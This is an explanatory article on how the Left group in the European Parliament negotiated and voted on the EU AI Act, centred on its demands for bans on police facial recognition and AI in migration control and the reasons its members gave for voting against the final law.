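# The Left group in the European Parliament and the EU AI Act

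## Who are The Left, and who negotiated the AI Act for the group?

The Left, or GUE/NGL, is the left-wing political group in the European Parliament. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) sit in groups by political affiliation rather than nationality, and these groups share out committee seats, speaking time and negotiating posts. Parliament negotiated the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, during its 2019–2024 term. The Left wanted a stricter Act than the one adopted, especially on police use of biometric surveillance and on AI in migration control. Most of its MEPs who took part in the final vote in March 2024 voted against the law.

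The Left was the smallest of Parliament's seven groups. In May 2022 it held 39 of 705 seats, according to the page *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* on HowTheyVote.eu, which compiles official voting records. France, Greece and Spain each supplied six MEPs and Germany five, with smaller numbers from Ireland, Portugal, Cyprus and elsewhere. The main national parties were La France Insoumise in France, Syriza in Greece, Podemos and United Left in Spain, and Die Linke in Germany. Several other parties had one MEP each, including the Czech Communist Party of Bohemia and Moravia.

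The initials stand for the French *Gauche unitaire européenne* (European United Left) and for Nordic Green Left, and the older form of the name began with "Confederal Group". In a confederal group, each national party keeps its own programme and its MEPs are free to vote differently from the rest, as they often did. The European Parliament's *Result of roll-call votes* (2021) for 6 October lists 33 members of The Left as voting against a resolution on relations with the United States, while the group's only abstainers were its six Syriza MEPs. *EU Digital COVID Certificate* (2022), a copy of the voting data published by the small German party Partei des Fortschritts, shows a wider split in a May 2022 vote on COVID certificates for non-EU nationals, with 19 members for, 10 against and 4 abstaining. A speech or an amendment from one member is therefore weak evidence of what the other 38 thought.

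### The law and its path through Parliament

An EU law of this kind starts as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. Parliament sends it to the committee responsible for the subject, which appoints one MEP as rapporteur to lead the work. Each of the other political groups can appoint a shadow rapporteur to negotiate with the rapporteur, and other committees may contribute opinions. MEPs table amendments, the rapporteur and shadows merge what they can into compromise texts, and the committee votes. The full Parliament, known as the plenary, then settles a negotiating position. Parliament's team next enters trilogues, which are closed talks with the Commission and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Any deal goes back to the plenary and the Council for a final vote, and by then MEPs can in practice only accept or reject the text.

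The AI Act bases its duties mainly on what people use AI for. In *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing for Parliament's research service, Madiega (2021) described the tiers in the Commission's draft. The draft prohibited a short list of practices, including social scoring by public authorities and certain kinds of manipulation. It also prohibited, with exceptions, police use of "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, which means identifying people live and at a distance, for example by their faces. Companies could sell high-risk systems, and authorities could use them, if the systems met requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. High-risk systems were safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices, plus systems in eight listed areas, including law enforcement and "migration, asylum and border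 control management". The draft imposed only transparency duties on chatbots and deepfakes, and no duties on other systems. Lawmakers later added separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. The draft therefore allowed most police and border uses under certain conditions, and The Left would contest this classification.

The dates below come from the European Parliament's joint committee report (2023), the Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, and later editions of the briefing by Madiega.

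- 21 April 2021: the Commission publishes its proposal.
- 16 December 2021: Parliament announces that two committees will lead jointly, Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) and Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE).
- 11 May 2023: IMCO and LIBE adopt their report.
- 14 June 2023: the plenary adopts its negotiating position, and trilogues begin the same month.
- December 2023: the negotiators reach a political agreement.
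- 13 March 2024: Parliament adopts the final text.
- 21 May 2024: the Council approves it.
- 12 July 2024: the EU's Official Journal publishes the Act, which enters into force in August.

### Konečná and Ernst

The change of December 2021 explains why The Left had two negotiators. In November 2021, while IMCO was still the only lead committee, Madiega listed one shadow rapporteur for the group, Kateřina Konečná, leader of the Czech communists. By the September 2024 edition, Madiega also listed Cornelia Ernst of Die Linke. The later list does not assign the two women to committees, but the earlier one makes Konečná's link to IMCO clear. Ernst's link to LIBE is a strong inference from the order of events and her other work. *37 Shadow reports of Cornelia ERNST*, a list on Parltrack, which republishes Parliament's data, has 29 files that belong to LIBE alone. They include asylum procedures,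 the screening of migrants at the EU's external borders, police access to electronic evidence and a 2021 report on AI in policing.

Konečná had worked on different areas of EU law. Parltrack's *40 Shadow reports of Kateřina KONEČNÁ* lists files on medicines, transport, machinery and radio equipment, and one earlier report on AI and European consumers. The two negotiators' backgrounds suited the bill, which was a product-safety law that also contained fundamental-rights rules.

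Konečná also worked on the Act in the transport committee, one of five that gave opinions. Parltrack's *368 Amendments of Kateřina KONEČNÁ related to 2021/0106(COD)* includes the amendments she tabled there in May 2022 and in the lead committees in June. The transport committee adopted its opinion that July by 37 votes to 1 with 4 abstentions, and the European Parliament's roll call shows that she cast the vote against. MEPs from other groups drafted that opinion and those of the industry, culture and legal affairs committees. When the lead committees voted in May 2023, members of The Left cast six of the 102 votes. The six were the two shadow rapporteurs, Malin Björk, José Gusmão, Anne-Sophie Pelletier and Miguel Urbán Crespo.

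Six out of 102 is a fair measure of the bargaining power of a shadow rapporteur from a small group. A shadow sees drafts early, sits in the meetings where the rapporteur assembles compromises, and can attend trilogues. A shadow can also get wording into the text when the rapporteur already agrees with it or wants a broader majority, but cannot veto anything. According to HowTheyVote.eu's seat numbers for May 2022, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the Socialists and Democrats (S&D) and the liberal Renew Europe had 424 seats between them. A majority takes 353 when every MEP is present, so the three groups could pass anything they agreed on without The Left.

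The Left's votes mattered most on questions that split the centre-right from everyone to its left, such as police facial recognition. If the EPP was opposed, S&D, Renew and the Greens together had 318 seats, short of a majority, and The Left's 39 would have lifted them to 357. Even then, almost every Renew member had to vote with them. The Left was also an awkward partner because it is a confederal group, so its shadow rapporteur could not promise all 39 votes. Anything a shadow rapporteur wins in Parliament's position also needs the governments' agreement in the trilogues.

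### The group's votes and demands before the Act

Parliament had begun passing non-binding resolutions on AI before the Commission's proposal, including three on 20 October 2020. The one on ethics passed by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020). The resolution asked the Commission for a law requiring compliance checks on high-risk systems, a right to redress, and limits on biometric recognition. The 2020 summary gives only the overall vote, so it does not show how The Left voted or why.

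Mick Wallace, an independent left-wing Irish MEP in the group, tabled amendments in committee that anticipated much of the later argument over the Act. Parltrack lists them in *19 Amendments of Mick WALLACE related to 2020/2012(INL)*. The committee's draft said that AI in law enforcement and border control "could enhance public safety and security" if its use was proportionate and necessary. Wallace proposed deleting this and called for a complete ban on AI in both fields. He also wanted to ban facial recognition in public areas and to ban "affect recognition", software that claims to read emotions, everywhere. The Commission's 2021 draft of the Act was far less restrictive on emotion recognition, requiring little more than that people be told about it.

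Wallace also argued that ethical AI would "inevitably conflict" with the profit motive of private companies, so an ethical framework could not replace binding law. He wanted public investment in non-proprietary AI and urgent rules on software that manages workers, which he thought employers would always set up to benefit themselves. These were one member's amendments, and the group often split, so other members might not have gone as far.

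The second resolution of that day dealt with civil liability, or who pays when an AI system causes harm. Parliament proposed that operators of high-risk systems should be liable even if they had taken every care, and should have to carry insurance. Compensation would be capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or serious immaterial harm that led to a financial loss. Operators of all other systems could avoid liability by proving that they were not at fault. The Left had two shadow rapporteurs on the file, Emmanuel Maurel in the legal affairs committee and Stelios Kouloglou in IMCO, according to the procedure file on Parltrack. The resolution passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The 25 votes against are too few to include the whole of The Left, but the total gives no further information about how the group voted.

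The third, on intellectual property, held that AI should have no legal personality and that only humans could be inventors, according to the European Parliament's *Making Artificial Intelligence ethical, safe and innovative*. In January 2021 Parliament added a resolution on civil and military uses of AI. It is not established how the group voted on either, or why. Wallace had already used the ethics file to demand a total ban on autonomous weapons "regardless of the degree of automation" and an end to EU funding for research into them. He was never going to win that through the AI Act, because the Commission's draft excluded systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes.

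The resolution on policing is the closest forerunner of the fight over the Act, and Ernst was the group's shadow rapporteur on it. LIBE approved the text in June 2021 by 36 votes to 24, with 6 abstentions (Agence Europe, *MEPs concerned about use of artificial intelligence by police and judicial authorities*). In plenary, some EPP members tried and failed to delete the call for a ban on mass biometric surveillance (Agence Europe, *MEPs vote in plenary on use of artificial intelligence by police*). Parliament adopted the resolution on 6 October 2021 by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police*, 2021).

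Its demands went well beyond the draft Act that the Commission had published six months earlier. Parliament wanted to bar police from using facial recognition for mass surveillance in public spaces, and to ban both private face databases, such as that of the American company Clearview AI, and predictive policing based on behavioural data. It also wanted to end projects like iBorderCtrl, a lie-detection system for travellers entering the EU. Rogal (2021), in *MEPs back ban on AI-driven mass and indiscriminate surveillance*, reported that S&D, Renew and the Greens voted unanimously for the resolution and that all but seven EPP members voted against it, but gave no figure for The Left. Ernst's post shows that the group had a negotiator on these questions before LIBE joined the work on the Act, but not how her colleagues voted.

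The group's vote is certain only for the last of the six resolutions. In May 2022 Parliament endorsed the report of its special committee on AI in a digital age by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions. No member of The Left voted in favour. According to HowTheyVote.eu, 26 voted against, 8 abstained and 5 did not vote, so the group cast most of the 34 votes against. Almost all members of S&D and the Greens, the groups closest to The Left, backed the report. The text presented AI as a global race in which Europe had fallen behind China and the United States, and called for the EU to set the world's standards. A left-wing MEP could have objected to that framing or to something else in the long report, but the voting record does not include reasons.

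## What did the group want changed in the law, above all on policing and borders?

The Left's amendments would have moved many police and border uses of AI to Article 5, the list of practices that are prohibited regardless of testing or paperwork. MEPs tabled their amendments in the IMCO and LIBE committees in June 2022. Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice-president of the Commission, told MEPs a year later that Parliament had dealt with about 3,300 amendments. Parltrack lists 368 under Konečná's name, most of them from the June 2022 round. Ernst may also have signed many of them, but the list leaves out co-signers.

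Outside policing, Konečná wanted to ban AI from hiring, promotion and dismissal, school admissions and student assessment, decisions on welfare benefits, and most credit scoring. The draft treated all of these uses as high-risk. She also proposed extending the ban on social scoring to private companies. Other amendments would have made any system used by a public authority high-risk, given people a right to complain to a regulator, protected the right to strike, and raised the top fine for companies from 6% to 10% of worldwide turnover.

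On policing, she proposed bans on software that predicts crimes from profiles of people or places, and on "crime analytics", which searches large collections of data for hidden patterns about individuals. She also proposed barring police from using private face databases, and barring anyone from building such databases by scraping photographs from social media or CCTV.

The table sets four of her changes beside the Commission's text.

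| Subject | Commission's draft, 2021 | Konečná's amendments, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in public places | Ban on live use by police, "unless and in as far as such use is strictly necessary" for three purposes | Ban on live and later use, by anyone, with no exceptions; ban on selling systems that could do this in public or online spaces (1238) |
| Risk assessment of migrants | High-risk: systems that assess "a security risk, a risk of irregular immigration, or a health risk" | Ban, except "for the sole purpose of identifying specific care and support needs" (1301) |
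| Lie detectors and emotion recognition | High-risk when police or border authorities use them | Ban on use by any public authority (1294); ban on all emotion recognition systems (1321) |
| AI in the EU's existing migration databases | Exempt, unless a later change in the law significantly alters the system | No exemption; evaluations of each database must take the Act's requirements into account (2947) |

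She also widened the definition of emotion recognition to include software that infers "deception" or "truthfulness", which would have made it hard to sell a lie detector under another name.

Many of the amendments come in pairs, one proposing a ban and the other something milder. Amendment 1324 would have banned tools that forecast migrants' movements to stop them, while 3219 would have added migration forecasting to the high-risk list. Amendment 1321 would have banned emotion recognition, while 1293 would have allowed it for health and research with the person's consent. One set of amendments would have removed the police exceptions for live facial recognition, and another would have kept them but extended the rules on court approval to online spaces. The milder versions may have been deliberate fallbacks, which would make sense for a small group, or Konečná may have signed texts that different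 colleagues had drafted.

### Police and facial recognition

Under the draft, police could run live facial recognition in streets, stations and shops only to look for victims of crime, including missing children, to act against certain threats to life or a terrorist attack, or to look for suspects in any of 32 kinds of offence, if the offence carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. A court or an independent authority had to approve each use, beforehand or, in an emergency, afterwards. A country also had to pass its own law before its police could use the technology for any of these purposes.

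Even without its exceptions, the ban covered only live identification by law enforcement. It did not stop a shopping centre from scanning its customers, or police from filming a demonstration and running identification software over the recording the next day. Konečná's amendment 1238 would have removed the exceptions and extended the ban to both cases.

Her reasons appear in her changes to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. The Commission had conceded there that live identification could "evoke a feeling of constant surveillance" and discourage people from exercising their freedom of assembly. Konečná kept that passage and added that such systems should therefore be prohibited. In another recital, the Commission acknowledged that errors in remote identification could lead to discrimination by age, ethnicity, sex or disability. It proposed record-keeping and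 human oversight as the remedy, but Konečná again proposed a ban. Better software could weaken the argument about errors, but a camera network that recognised everyone perfectly would give people more reason to feel watched.

In November 2022 MEPs from The Left, S&D, the Greens and Renew met 20 campaign organisations in Parliament to discuss how far the ban should go. Ten MEPs hosted the meeting, among them Brando Benifei, the S&D co-rapporteur. *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States*, a press release by Patrick Breyer, the German Pirate MEP who chaired the discussion, records several commitments to refuse any trilogue deal without a ban on biometric mass surveillance. Ernst contributed a statement, which Breyer read out but the release does not quote. The Left was therefore part of this alliance, but the detailed arguments on record come from its partners. Birgit Sippel of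 S&D, for instance, said that even error-free systems would be unacceptable. Rob Rooken, who followed the file for the right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists, was in the audience and also backed an ambitious ban.

The EPP thought a ban without exceptions put principle ahead of people's safety. Its MEP Jeroen Lenaers argued this in the plenary debate of 13 June 2023, recorded in the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023). He said that among abducted children who die, 76% do so within three hours of disappearing, so police should be free to use every available tool in those hours. He wanted exceptions for missing children, terrorist attacks and serious criminals, and thought the Commission had already struck the right balance. His colleague Geoffroy Didier accused the groups to the EPP's left of putting ideology before safety.

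Lenaers's example is the best one for live identification in particular, because a search of recordings that waits for a judge may come too late. His figure shows that speed matters, but he offered no evidence that facial recognition finds abducted children within three hours.

Opponents replied that even a narrow exception requires broad surveillance. Patrick Breyer argued in *Historic vote* (2023) that cameras have to scan every passer-by to find one person, and that police would always have grounds to keep scanning because courts always have warrants out for many people. He also cited false alarm rates of up to 99%, which are possible even with fairly accurate software. If 100,000 people cross a station in a day, one of them is wanted, and the software wrongly flags one face in a thousand, police get about 100 false alerts and at most one correct one. Petar Vitanov of S&D added that criminals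 would learn to hide from the cameras while innocent people suffered from the mistakes. He told MEPs about a Pentagon test in which soldiers evaded an AI detector by somersaulting, hiding under cardboard boxes and, in one case, dressing up as a tree. That system detected human figures and did not match faces, so the test is weaker evidence about facial recognition than he implied.

The EPP lost this argument in Parliament twice. On 11 May 2023 IMCO and LIBE rejected the EPP's amendment to allow live identification, though the group had won a compromise that let police identify people from recordings with a court's permission. A week before the plenary vote, the EPP surprised the other groups by tabling amendments to restore the Commission's exceptions, according to Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying*. The plenary rejected all of them on 14 June,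 according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position and confirm ban*, which doesn't give the vote counts.

Parliament's position still fell short of what Konečná had asked for. According to Pingen (2023), in *EP's Amendments to the AI Act*, it banned all live identification in public places but let police identify people from recordings when prosecuting serious crimes, with judicial authorisation.

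### Migrants and borders

The disagreement over migration concerned several tools. Risk assessment software rates an individual traveller or asylum seeker as a possible security threat, health risk or irregular migrant. Forecasting tools predict where groups of people will move, and The Left objected to using them to stop people from reaching or crossing a border. Emotion recognition and lie detectors are supposed to show whether an applicant is telling the truth. The disagreement also covered the EU's own databases on foreigners, including the Visa Information System and Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints.

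The draft exempted AI in those databases if it was already in place a year after the Act began to apply. An exempt system could stay outside the rules indefinitely unless new legislation led to a significant redesign. At the November meeting, Sippel called this a loophole and, like Konečná, wanted the exemption deleted.

Governments had practical reasons to want such tools. Border officials must decide quickly about people who may have few documents, and a risk score can help them choose whom to check more closely. A forecast of arrivals can help a country prepare beds and staff, and drones can find people who need rescue. The Commission's recital on migration gave the vulnerability of the people affected as the reason for classing these systems as high-risk, so that authorities would have to use accurate, transparent and non-discriminatory ones.

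Whether that is enough depends on the tool. Testing might reveal that risk-scoring software treats some nationalities unfairly, and a regulator could then demand changes. Lie detectors are harder to defend in this way, because critics doubt that they measure anything real. If border guards use a migration forecast to intercept people before they can ask for asylum, a more accurate forecast makes the harm worse, and none of the technical requirements would prevent it. Konečná's ban therefore covered forecasts meant to prevent migration or border crossings, or reasonably likely to lead to that, but would have left a country free to estimate how many beds it needed.

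Campaigners had some evidence of this kind of harm. PICUM, a network of organisations for undocumented migrants, and the Border Violence Monitoring Network responded to the committee vote in a statement, *AI Act*. In it, the Border Violence Monitoring Network reported 38 testimonies since 2018 that mention a drone before an illegal pushback, in which people are forced back over a border without a chance to claim asylum. These pushbacks involved 1,076 people. Testimonies collected by campaigners cannot show how common the practice is, and drones are surveillance equipment, not forecasting software. But the testimonies do show why the same organisations, which accept drones for search and rescue, objected to using them to find people to expel.

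In May 2023 the committees gave the critics part of what they wanted. They banned emotion recognition at borders, and they added forecasting tools and border surveillance systems to the high-risk list, much as Konečná's milder amendments had proposed. Other MEPs may have proposed the same, so hers may not have been the source. The ban on predictive policing also covered some profiling of migrants. The committees did not ban forecasting or all individual risk assessment, and they gave the EU databases four years to comply. PICUM welcomed the end of the databases' open-ended exemption but feared that legislators would use the four years to weaken the safeguards.

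### The plenary amendments of June 2023

MEPs who wanted stronger bans tried again in plenary. Konečná said she could not support the text unless Parliament accepted the amendments she and Ernst had tabled. Her speech was about schools and workplaces and did not mention police or borders. She objected that AI used to select job applicants or dismiss workers would no longer automatically count as high-risk, and that employers could use AI to monitor staff without their consent, which she called a "corporate dystopia".

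Which amendments were hers and Ernst's is not established. HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) gives the number of each amendment that went to a vote and its place in the Act, but no author. A voting guide by the European Civic Forum, a network of associations, describes the subjects of most of the ones that matter here:

- **772:** profiling and risk assessment of people in migration
- **773:** predictive analytics and forecasting in migration
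- **776 and 790, which were identical:** automated monitoring of behaviour in public spaces
- **780:** forecasting systems used to stop individuals or groups from crossing borders

The guide recommended voting for all of these. It did not cover amendments 778 and 779, whose subject is not established. Like 780, they were to go after the second paragraph of Article 5. The description of 780 closely resembles Konečná's committee amendment 1324, so The Left is a plausible author, but campaigners and MEPs in other groups wanted the same ban.

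The only vote count available is for the ban on automated behaviour monitoring, which failed by 277 votes to 306, with 38 abstentions, according to Breyer, who supported it. It would have passed if 15 MEPs had switched from voting against to voting for. Breyer's figures come from a press release, not the official roll call, and do not show how The Left voted. Parliament's adopted position contains no separate ban on migration risk assessment or forecasting, so amendments 772, 773 and 780 must also have failed, by unknown margins.

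### What became of the demands

Parliament lost its ban on live facial recognition in the trilogues. Svenja Hahn, Renew's shadow rapporteur in IMCO, had warned at the November meeting that the member states wanted these tools and that only Germany opposed them in the Council. The final Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, lets police use live identification for purposes very close to those in the Commission's draft, although a suspect's offence must now carry a maximum sentence of at least four years instead of three. The EPP thus got most of what the plenary had refused it six months before the deal.

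The governments also gained an exclusion for national security that the Commission's draft had not contained. In 2022 Konečná had tried to limit any such exclusion by providing that EU law would still apply to activities within its scope. The final wording exempts systems used exclusively for national security, whoever uses them, so it can cover private contractors as well as intelligence services. She had also wanted every public authority to register its uses of AI in a public database. Police and border authorities instead register theirs in a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read, so a migrant's lawyer cannot look there to find out which system assessed a client.

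Two of her demands, both with support well beyond The Left, did become law. The Act bans the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and its ban on social scoring covers private companies.

| Demand in Konečná's amendments | Parliament's position, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No live facial recognition in public places | Ban without exceptions | Ban for police, with exceptions for finding victims and missing people, preventing imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, and finding suspects in listed serious crimes; prior approval except in emergencies |
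| No identification from recordings | Ban, except for serious crimes with a court's permission | High-risk; police generally need approval to search for a particular suspect, at the latest within 48 hours |
| No predictive policing | Ban | Ban only where a prediction about a person rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| No emotion recognition or lie detectors | Ban on emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and education | Ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons; high-risk for police and borders |
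| No risk assessment of individual migrants | High-risk, with no separate ban | High-risk |
| No forecasting to stop border crossings | High-risk | No ban, and not on the high-risk list |
| No exemption for EU migration databases | Four years to comply | Until the end of 2030 for systems in place before August 2027 |
| EU law to limit any national security exemption | No national security exclusion | Full exclusion for systems used exclusively for national security |
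| Public register of all AI use by public authorities | Public register that includes public authorities' use of high-risk systems | Non-public section for police, migration and border systems |

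## How did the group vote on the AI Act, and why was it divided?

MEPs voted on the text as a whole four times. The lead committees voted on Parliament's negotiating position in May 2023, and the plenary did so in June. In February 2024 the committees voted on the deal reached in the trilogues, and the plenary did so in March. How each member of The Left voted is clear for the first and last of these votes. Both times, most of the group's voters opposed the Act, while a minority voted for it or abstained.

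### The committee vote of May 2023

The IMCO and LIBE committees adopted their report on 11 May 2023 by 83 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023), Left members Cornelia Ernst, Kateřina Konečná, Anne-Sophie Pelletier and Miguel Urbán Crespo voted against, while Malin Björk and José Gusmão abstained. The other three opponents came from the right: two Swedish members of the EPP and a Slovak from the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR). All 23 S&D members voted in favour, as did all 11 Greens/EFA members, including the Pirates Patrick Breyer and Marcel Kolaja.

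The result seems strange at first, because the report banned live facial recognition in public places without exceptions, as The Left had demanded. Konečná and Ernst explained their objections a month later, in the plenary debate of 13 June. The transcript is on the European Parliament's Irish-language page *An Gníomh um an Intleacht Shaorga* (2023).

Konečná objected to a condition the committees had added, which classed a system in a listed area as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. She thought software that makes decisions about jobs and schools always poses such a risk. Her support still depended on the amendments she and Ernst had tabled.

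Ernst wanted the facial recognition ban to cover recordings as well as live images. She added that "we" would not agree to any regulation that helped perfect human rights violations at the EU's external borders. The committees' text disappointed her on both points.

The two negotiators had won one large demand, but they voted no because they thought their other demands mattered too much. Voting no in May also carried little risk, because the report was certain to pass and the plenary could still amend it. It is unclear why Pelletier and Urbán Crespo joined them in voting no, or why Björk and Gusmão abstained.

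### The votes of June 2023 and February 2024

The plenary adopted the negotiating position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023). How The Left's members voted is not established, except that 28 votes against are too few for the whole group to have voted no.

The speeches do not settle the question either. Konečná's condition makes it unlikely that she voted yes, but her warning does not confirm how she voted. Clare Daly, an Irish member of the group, told MEPs not to "believe the hype" and expected AI to serve surveillance and control. She then said the EPP should be ashamed of going back on the compromise it had negotiated in committee. Four of her colleagues had voted against that compromise, but Daly evidently preferred it to what the EPP wanted.

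Campaigners who shared many of the group's aims were fairly pleased. The digital rights network EDRi, in a statement carried by EUbusiness (2023), called Parliament's position "in many ways a win for fundamental rights". In the headline of *Historic vote in the European Parliament* (2023), Access Now welcomed a ban on dangerous surveillance, "but not for migrant people at the borders". Campaign organisations could praise some parts of the text and condemn others, but MEPs had to cast a single vote on the whole text.

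On 13 February 2024 the committees approved the trilogue deal by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs approve Interinstitutional Agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*. The identities of the eight opponents are not established. Few obstacles to the deal becoming law remained. Clark (2024), in *EU’s AI Act passes crucial parliament vote*, reported that the national governments' ambassadors had approved the text at the start of the month, despite earlier doubts about France and Germany.

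### The final vote of March 2024

Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Of The Left's 37 members, 4 voted for the Act, 21 voted against, 4 abstained and 8 did not vote, according to HowTheyVote.eu. The group held about 5% of the seats but cast almost half of the votes against. Both of its shadow rapporteurs and both co-chairs, Manon Aubry and Martin Schirdewan, voted against.

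The names below come from the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2024), which lists members by surname and political group. The table adds each member's national party or electoral list.

| Party or list | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| La France Insoumise list (France) | Maurel | Aubry, Chaibi, Mesure, Omarjee, Pelletier | |
| Unidas Podemos list (Spain) | | Caro Maya, Rodríguez Palop, Sanz Selva, Urbán Crespo, Villanueva Ruiz | |
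| Die Linke (Germany) | | Ernst, Schirdewan | Michels, Scholz |
| Independents (Ireland) | | Daly, Flanagan, Wallace | |
| Left Bloc (Portugal) | | Gusmão, Matias | |
| Portuguese Communist Party | | Pereira, Pimenta Lopes | |
| Workers' Party of Belgium | | Botenga | |
| Communist Party of Bohemia and Moravia (Czechia) | | Konečná | |
| Left Party (Sweden) | Björk | | |
| Red–Green Alliance (Denmark) | Villumsen | | |
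| Party for the Animals (Netherlands) | Hazekamp | | |
| Sinn Féin (Ireland) | | | MacManus |
| Syriza (Greece) | | | Papadimoulis |

The group split mostly along party lines. The Spanish and Portuguese members all voted against the Act, while the only Swedish, Danish and Dutch members who voted all supported it. Emmanuel Maurel, the one French supporter, won his seat on La France Insoumise's list but belonged to a smaller party. Die Linke was the exception because it split internally. Ernst had negotiated the Act for the group, but two of the three other Die Linke members who took part in the vote abstained instead of following her.

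The fifth Die Linke member, Özlem Demirel, voted on the European Media Freedom Act immediately beforehand but does not appear in the AI Act roll call. The same is true of Konstantinos Arvanitis and Stelios Kouloglou, both elected for Syriza. They may have stepped out, had trouble with the voting machine or chosen not to take part, so they can't be counted with either side. The other five non-voters did not vote on either act.

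A split of this size was not unusual for a confederal group. The Left had just been less united on the Media Freedom Act, when 21 of its members voted for, 3 voted against and 8 abstained.

Two of the six who had voted in committee changed their position. Gusmão went from abstaining to voting against, which fits the loss of the facial recognition ban in the trilogues. Björk abstained on the stronger text in May, then supported the weaker one in March. Her reasons are not established, but she may have seen the first vote as a chance to press for more and the second as a choice between this law and none.

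### The reasons members gave

Three members of the group spoke in the debate on 12 March, the day before the vote, and all three voted no. Their speeches are in the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2024).

Konečná, speaking for the group, blamed the deal on haste. She accused Commission President Ursula von der Leyen of a furious desire to be first at something, whether or not the regulation was any good. She said the text permitted biometric surveillance and put the profits of the richest ahead of safety, and that it would be better to come second than to tell the world that snooping on citizens was fine. She hoped the next Parliament would not let itself be pushed into an agreement at any price.

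Ernst was more measured and called better protection for employees a good thing. But she thought a long list of exceptions had hollowed out the ban on live facial recognition, and that the lack of bans on AI in migration and border control was just as bad.

Sandra Pereira, a Portuguese communist, also objected to exceptions in the Act, but her main argument went well beyond it. She said that in a society driven by profit, employers would use AI tools to exploit workers more. She wanted workers to benefit from AI through shorter hours, higher pay and earlier retirement. An EU product-safety law would not do that, so probably no realistic version of the Act would have satisfied her.

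These are the stated reasons of three of the 21 opponents. The other 18 may well have agreed, especially since Konečná spoke on the group's behalf. But she did not speak for the eight members who voted yes or abstained the next day, and their reasons are not established.

The four members of The Left who abstained did not necessarily oppose the Act. Svenja Hahn, Renew's negotiator, also abstained, after saying in the same debate that Parliament had improved the Commission's proposal but that she regretted it did not do more for civil rights and innovation. The Left's members could have had similarly mixed motives, or quite different ones.

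### Why the Greens and Social Democrats voted yes

The groups closest to The Left had also wanted a stricter law. S&D nevertheless voted for the Act by 129 to 0 with one abstention, and the Greens by 58 to 6.

Sergey Lagodinsky, one of the Greens' two negotiators, told MEPs that the law was weaker than Parliament had wanted but much better than an "AI Wild West". He pointed to the ban on emotion recognition for students and employees, the duty to assess effects on fundamental rights, and the new rules for general-purpose models. His colleague Kim van Sparrentak voted for the Act but promised to keep fighting for stronger bans and for mandatory testing of all large language models and image generators, not only the largest. In a Greens/EFA press release, she linked the Act to the Dutch child benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and said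 people would never again stand empty-handed against a computer.

Petar Vitanov of the S&D attributed the Act's shortcomings to the Council. He said Parliament had fought and had secured some bans, stricter safeguards on biometric identification and rules for foundation models.

Lagodinsky and Ernst judged some of the same provisions differently. He listed the high-risk status of migration AI among the Greens' achievements, while she counted the lack of bans in that area as one of the Act's two main failures. Lagodinsky also overstated what the text did, because the final Act left migration forecasting off the high-risk list.

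### Why the Pirates voted no

Four of the six Green votes against came from the Pirates: Breyer, Kolaja, Markéta Gregorová and Mikuláš Peksa. The other two came from French members of the Green group, Benoît Biteau and Damien Carême.

In a statement published by European Pirates (2024), Breyer said the Act gave governments "an instruction manual" for biometric mass surveillance. He objected that it allowed live face recognition, automated monitoring of behaviour and AI lie detectors. Kolaja was more torn. He was glad to have negotiated rules for software that watches students during online exams and can mistake a noise in a dormitory corridor for cheating. But he could not vote for a law that he thought legalised camera networks that could track where people had been and with whom.

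Breyer and Kolaja voted for the committee text in May 2023 but against the final Act, as did Rob Rooken of the ECR, who also wanted a broad ban on biometric identification. The two Pirates turned against the law because of what happened in the trilogues, and Rooken may have done the same. Ernst, Konečná, Pelletier and Urbán Crespo had opposed it before the trilogues began, so the loss of the ban cannot be what turned them against it. It did give them a better argument, and Konečná, who had talked about workplaces and schools in June 2023, put surveillance at the centre of her speech in March 2024.

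### What could a no vote achieve, and what did a yes vote endorse?

The Left could not have stopped the Act by voting no, because adoption needed only a majority of the votes cast. Even if every S&D, Green and Left member who voted yes had voted no, the Act would have passed by 332 votes to 237.

The law was going to pass anyway, so The Left's members did not risk an AI Wild West by voting no. This weakens Lagodinsky's argument as a reason for them to vote yes. S&D was in a different position because Benifei had been co-rapporteur, and disowning its own deal would have made it harder for S&D to negotiate the next one.

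It also weakens the case for voting no, since rejection would not have brought the ban back. A no vote could only send the signal Konečná talked about, to voters and to future negotiators, which has some value three months before an election. But a group that votes no when its votes aren't needed puts little pressure on anyone, and if its partners expect a no whatever they concede, they have less reason to concede anything.

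The Act does not itself authorise police to use live facial recognition, because each country still needs its own law, which may be stricter. If the Act had failed, police would not have lost any power to use the technology, and only data protection law, national constitutions and the courts would have constrained governments. Kolaja's complaint that the Act legalises the technology is therefore overstated.

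Breyer's point about the instruction manual is better. A government that wants such cameras can now point to purposes and procedures that the EU has approved, which makes the cameras easier to defend at home. In March 2024, neither side had evidence on whether more governments would install them as a result. Lagodinsky also overstated his case when he said the Act made indiscriminate mass surveillance impossible, because Breyer's earlier objection about scanning every passer-by applies to the Act's exceptions too.

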